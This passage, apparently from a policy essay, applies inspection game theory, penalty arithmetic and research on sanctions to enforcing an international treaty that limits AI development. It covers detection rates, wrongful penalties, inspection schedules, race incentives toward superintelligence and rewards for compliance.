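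When a player rather than a computer set the penalty, the enforcers chose more detection when penalties were higher. The potential takers didn't expect this, even though they could earn money by guessing correctly. Their average estimate of the risk of being caught was almost the same at every penalty. A one-off game for small sums is weak evidence about governments, which have intelligence agencies to study their inspectors. Still, an AI inspectorate shouldn't assume that a harsh penalty will make it look vigilant. It could publish how many visits it makes and how often it catches staged violations, without revealing the settings of its monitoring systems.

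### The cost of punishing the innocent

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent states and companies. If they may suffer the penalty anyway, they have less reason to comply. Let w be the chance that the council punishes an innocent party. The condition becomes:

F > G × (1 – p) ÷ (p – w)

If a violator stands to gain $10 billion and the council has a 50 per cent chance of punishing it, the penalty must be at least $10 billion to deter the violation, assuming the council never punishes the innocent. The minimum rises to $12.5 billion if the council punishes 10 per cent of innocent parties, and to $50 billion if it punishes 40 per cent. If the council punishes innocent and guilty parties equally often, no penalty deters violations.

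When a penalty deters everyone, all the parties that the council still punishes are innocent. Take 10,000 sites and the invented indicator used for the warehouse, which flags 80 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of innocent sites. Suppose also that inspectors find proof at 60 per cent of guilty sites and wrongly report it at one innocent site in 1,000. The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter a $10 billion violation, and what innocent sites would pay if nobody cheated:

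| The council punishes a site after | Smallest penalty | Innocent sites punished | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | $2.7 billion | 500 | $1.3 trillion |
| Two independent flags | $5.6 billion | 25 | $141 billion |
| One flag and an inspection that finds proof | $10.8 billion | 0.5 on average | $5 billion |

Punishing sites after one flag allows the smallest penalty but would be ruinous for innocent operators. Requiring proof from an inspection calls for a penalty four times as large but cuts innocent operators' losses by more than 99 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of the 500 inspections, which would be far less than $1.3 trillion. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty on the mathematics of verification, points out that both the inspector and the inspected party want to avoid false alarms. They could therefore agree on better tests even if they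 agreed on little else.

### When inspectors and violators anticipate each other

The calculations so far treat the chance of punishment as fixed, but inspectors decide how often to visit, partly based on how much cheating they expect. Ferguson and Melolidakis write in *On the Inspection Game* that Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s as it applies to checking for violations of arms control treaties.

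A simple version of this "inspection game", adapted from Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, has two players. Each month State B decides whether to cheat while the inspectorate decides whether to visit, and neither knows the other's choice. A visit costs the inspectorate 1 and always catches cheating. A missed violation costs the inspectorate 10. State B gains 10 if it cheats unseen, and pays a penalty of 10 if inspectors catch it:

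| | Inspectors visit | Inspectors stay away |
|---|---|---|
| State B cheats | State B –10, inspectorate –1 | State B +10, inspectorate –10 |
| State B complies | State B 0, inspectorate –1 | State B 0, inspectorate 0 |

If State B always complied, the inspectorate would save money by staying away, and State B would then start to cheat. If the inspectorate responded by visiting every month, State B would stop cheating, and the visits would again look like a waste. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, each with a frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

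- **The inspectorate** loses 1 by visiting, and 10 times the chance of cheating by staying away. These are equal when State B cheats 10 per cent of the time.
- **State B** is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of a visit is G ÷ (G + F). With a gain and a penalty of 10 each, this is 50 per cent.

The penalty affects only how often inspectors visit. If it rises from 10 to 90, they need to visit in only 10 per cent of months instead of 50, but State B still cheats 10 per cent of the time, and inspectors catch only a tenth of its violations instead of half. Tsebelis (1990) similarly found that, under a wide variety of conditions, a harsher penalty has no effect on crime once both police and criminals have adjusted.

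In this game, the way to reduce cheating is to make inspections cheaper or missed violations more damaging to the inspectorate. If a visit cost 0.5 instead of 1, State B would cheat only 5 per cent of the time. This is a reason to spend money on meters and automatic records, which make each check cheaper.

People don't respond to penalties exactly as theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants play for money at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to check them. Theory predicted that a higher penalty would cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave thefts at 50 per cent. Both fell, but inspections fell by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties work because people aren't perfect strategists.

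Governments may calculate more carefully than participants in an experiment, but their inspectorates are probably slower to adjust. An inspectorate with a fixed annual budget can't cut its visits as soon as a penalty rises, so the higher penalty would deter violations in the meantime.

### Committing to inspections in advance

Maschler found that an inspectorate does better if it chooses its inspection rate first and can't change it. Suppose it announces a visit rate just above 50 per cent and lets State B check that each month's draw is random. State B then expects to lose by cheating, so it complies every month. The inspectorate's average loss, counting both visits and missed violations, falls from 1 a month to about 0.5. A heavier penalty also becomes useful again, because a penalty of 90 would let the inspectorate deter State B by visiting just over 10 per cent of the time.

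The number of inspections matters too. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspectorate has a limited number of visits. The inspected party can count them, and it complies while visits remain and cheats once they run out.

Suppose the inspectorate has one visit to use over two months, and the penalty equals the gain from cheating. The inspectorate's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. State B complies in the first month and cheats in the second only if the visit has already happened, so it cheats with a probability of one third. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the inspectorate can visit in the first month with a probability of only one in eleven, which reduces the probability that State B cheats to one in eleven as well.

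The draft AI treaties by Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year. A state that had received its twentieth in October could cheat until January with little fear of another. The treaty could allow a few extra inspections, chosen at random, after a state reached the limit, so that the state would never know it was safe from inspection.

Commitment also fails if inspectors would rather catch violators than prevent violations. An inspectorate that received a large bonus for each discovery might visit just rarely enough to tempt states into cheating, a danger Andreozzi (2004) points out in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*. Inspectors should therefore earn the same whether or not they find anything.

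An inspectorate can't commit to a schedule of challenge inspections if each one needs an accusation. It could commit to routine visits, or to inspections that follow automatically from an anomaly. But if the commitment deterred violations, inspectors would find nothing year after year, and members would be tempted to cut the inspectorate's budget. Funding it for several years at a time would help.

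### How often sanctions work

The number of sanctions programmes worldwide rose from about 200 to about 600 in the ten years to 2023, according to a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025). The review also found that 27 per cent of world trade was subject to some kind of sanction.

The best-known attempt to measure the success of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its second edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded.

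Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hufbauer and his co-authors included cases where sanctions contributed substantially to a good result, even alongside military pressure, while Pape asked whether sanctions could work without force. Hufbauer later conceded in Cato Unbound that "success is in the eye of the beholder". Pape's figure is more relevant to a treaty that relies on trade penalties alone. Hufbauer's higher figure is a better guide to what sanctions can add to other pressure, as they may have done in Iran.

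Both figures leave out threats, so they could make sanctions look much weaker than they are. If a threat works, nobody has to impose the sanctions, and the cases that remain involve the most stubborn governments. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 governments want to break a rule. Fear of sanctions stops 60 of them before anyone makes a threat, and explicit threats stop another 20. Other countries then impose sanctions on the remaining 20, and four give in. Sanctions have prevented or ended 84 of the 100 violations, but the success rate of imposed sanctions is only 20 per cent.

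*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) tries to correct for this by collecting cases of threats as well as sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended as threats. Not all of the 567 were successes, because they include bluffs that the threatening government dropped. Governments may also choose to threaten countries they expect to give in, which would make threats look more effective than they would be against a determined violator. IAI, an Italian research institute, concludes that the record of sanctions looks "somewhat stronger" once threats are counted.

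Even these data miss the cases that matter most for a treaty. Many countries have permanent laws that threaten sanctions for offences such as spreading nuclear weapons. Morgan and colleagues exclude the states that obeyed such laws, because including them would make threats look far more effective than they are. The exclusion is sensible, since most of those states never wanted a bomb, but some may have wanted one and decided against it for fear of sanctions, and no one can count them. Nearly half of the cases in the data are also pure trade disputes, in which giving way is a much smaller concession than abandoning a weapons programme.

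Recent reviews are no more encouraging about imposed sanctions. CNAS (2019), a US think tank, put the consensus success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods. Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, lists five data sets and sums up the record as "statistical mediocrity".

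Economic damage doesn't reliably produce political change. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work only if the countries imposing them can bear their own losses, block the target's access to other markets and credibly promise to lift the sanctions when it complies. He also warns that gradual escalation gives the target time to adapt. CNAS likewise advises causing major damage immediately.

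That advice conflicts with the case for gradual penalties, which leave time to correct mistakes. In the timetable for State B, members keep selling it chips until day 37, so it could stockpile them. The treaty could suspend chip deliveries on day 0 and resume them if the council cleared State B. Broader trade sanctions could still wait, since a month's warning is too short for a state to reorganise its economy.

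### Deterrence in an AI race

A company's gain from cheating is usually limited to what it can earn from a model. A state may expect to gain much more. If its leaders think superintelligence would give them a decisive military advantage, they may accept almost any economic loss to get it. If they also fear that a rival is cheating, they will be more tempted to cheat themselves, because complying could mean losing the race.

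Let R be the loss the state expects if it complies and its rival gets ahead. Assume that it suffers the same loss if it cheats and inspectors stop its project. The condition is then:

F > (G + R) × (1 – p) ÷ p

Suppose that G and R are each $500 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed $1 trillion. The table shows how one change at a time would affect this figure. All the amounts are invented, and leaders wouldn't really put a price on national survival, but the comparison shows which changes matter most:

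| Change | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion |
| The chance of punishment rises to 90% | $111 billion |
| Inspectors detect the project but nobody stops it | $2 trillion |
| A violator forfeits a $100 billion reward | $900 billion |
| The state becomes sure that its rival is complying | $500 billion |
| Leaders see a 5% chance that their own project would cause a $10 trillion disaster | $450 billion |

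Better detection has the largest effect. It can also make each state more confident that its rival is complying, which reduces R. With a 90 per cent chance of punishment and no fear of the rival, the necessary penalty would fall to about $56 billion, well under 1 per cent of the annual output of the United States or China. Their trading partners could inflict such a loss, but might not be willing to bear their own losses.

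Monitors have to find a secret project before it succeeds, because a state that already had a decisive advantage could ignore a fine and perhaps deter anyone from collecting it. The warehouse's 35-hour run would usually be over before inspectors knew about it, but a run of that size wouldn't give anyone a decisive advantage in 2026. A project that would give one would probably need far more chips and time. If monitors had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, they would catch a 12-month project 72 per cent of the time and a 24-month project 92 per cent. Doubling the project's length would cut the necessary penalty from about $390 billion to $87 billion. This adds to the case for continuous monitoring, which would leave few chips for a secret project and so slow it down.

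Stopping the project matters even more when the gain is very large. In the table, the penalty needed doubles if the project continues. If the state keeps inspectors out and its chips don't need outside permission to run, the only ways left to stop the project are sabotage and military force, which both risk escalation.

### Paying states to comply

Rewards could include access to advanced chips, shared medical models or investment in power stations. A reward deters cheating only if violators lose it, and an undetected cheat would still receive it. The threat of losing a reward therefore deters cheating as much as a penalty of equal value would, but it is easier to enforce because members only have to stop providing the reward.

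Rewards cost more than penalties when most states comply. Threatening 100 countries with a $5 billion penalty costs little if none of them cheats, but paying each of them $5 billion costs $500 billion. Some governments might also seek larger payments by threatening to cheat.

*Encouraging compliance* (2014) explains that, in theory, fines reduce violations in the inspection game but bonuses for compliance increase them. Bonuses have this effect because an inspector who has to pay one whenever a visit finds no violation will want to make fewer visits. In the game with State B, a bonus of 1, paid by the inspectorate, would raise the rate of cheating from 10 to about 18 per cent.

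An experiment by the same researchers partly supports the theory. Participants acting as workers chose between high and low effort while their employers decided whether to inspect them. In *Bankers, beware*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues report that bonuses didn't make people work harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19 per cent more with fines. A treaty could keep the inspectorate from saving money by skipping inspections if it paid rewards from a separate fund.

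Rewards can also persuade a state to join a treaty, whereas heavy penalties give it a reason to stay out. A sensible treaty would probably use rewards to attract members, and deter cheating by threatening to withdraw those rewards and impose other penalties.

### Changing what leaders believe

Leaders who think superintelligence might destroy their own country have less to gain from building it. Suppose success would be worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If they put the chance of disaster above about 9 per cent, they would expect to lose by going ahead, and no penalty would be needed to deter them. Shared safety research could change their estimate, particularly if their own scientists took part.

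Governments may still race even if they agree about the danger. Each may think its own engineers would be more careful than its rival's, and therefore that finishing first is the safest outcome. Each may also suspect that the other's warnings are meant to slow it down. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests he saw falling behind as the greater risk.

Penalties matter most when governments are worried enough about superintelligence to sign a strict treaty but are still tempted to cheat. If both governments were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, they would need inspections mainly to catch reckless companies and officials, and if neither believed it, they would probably never sign.
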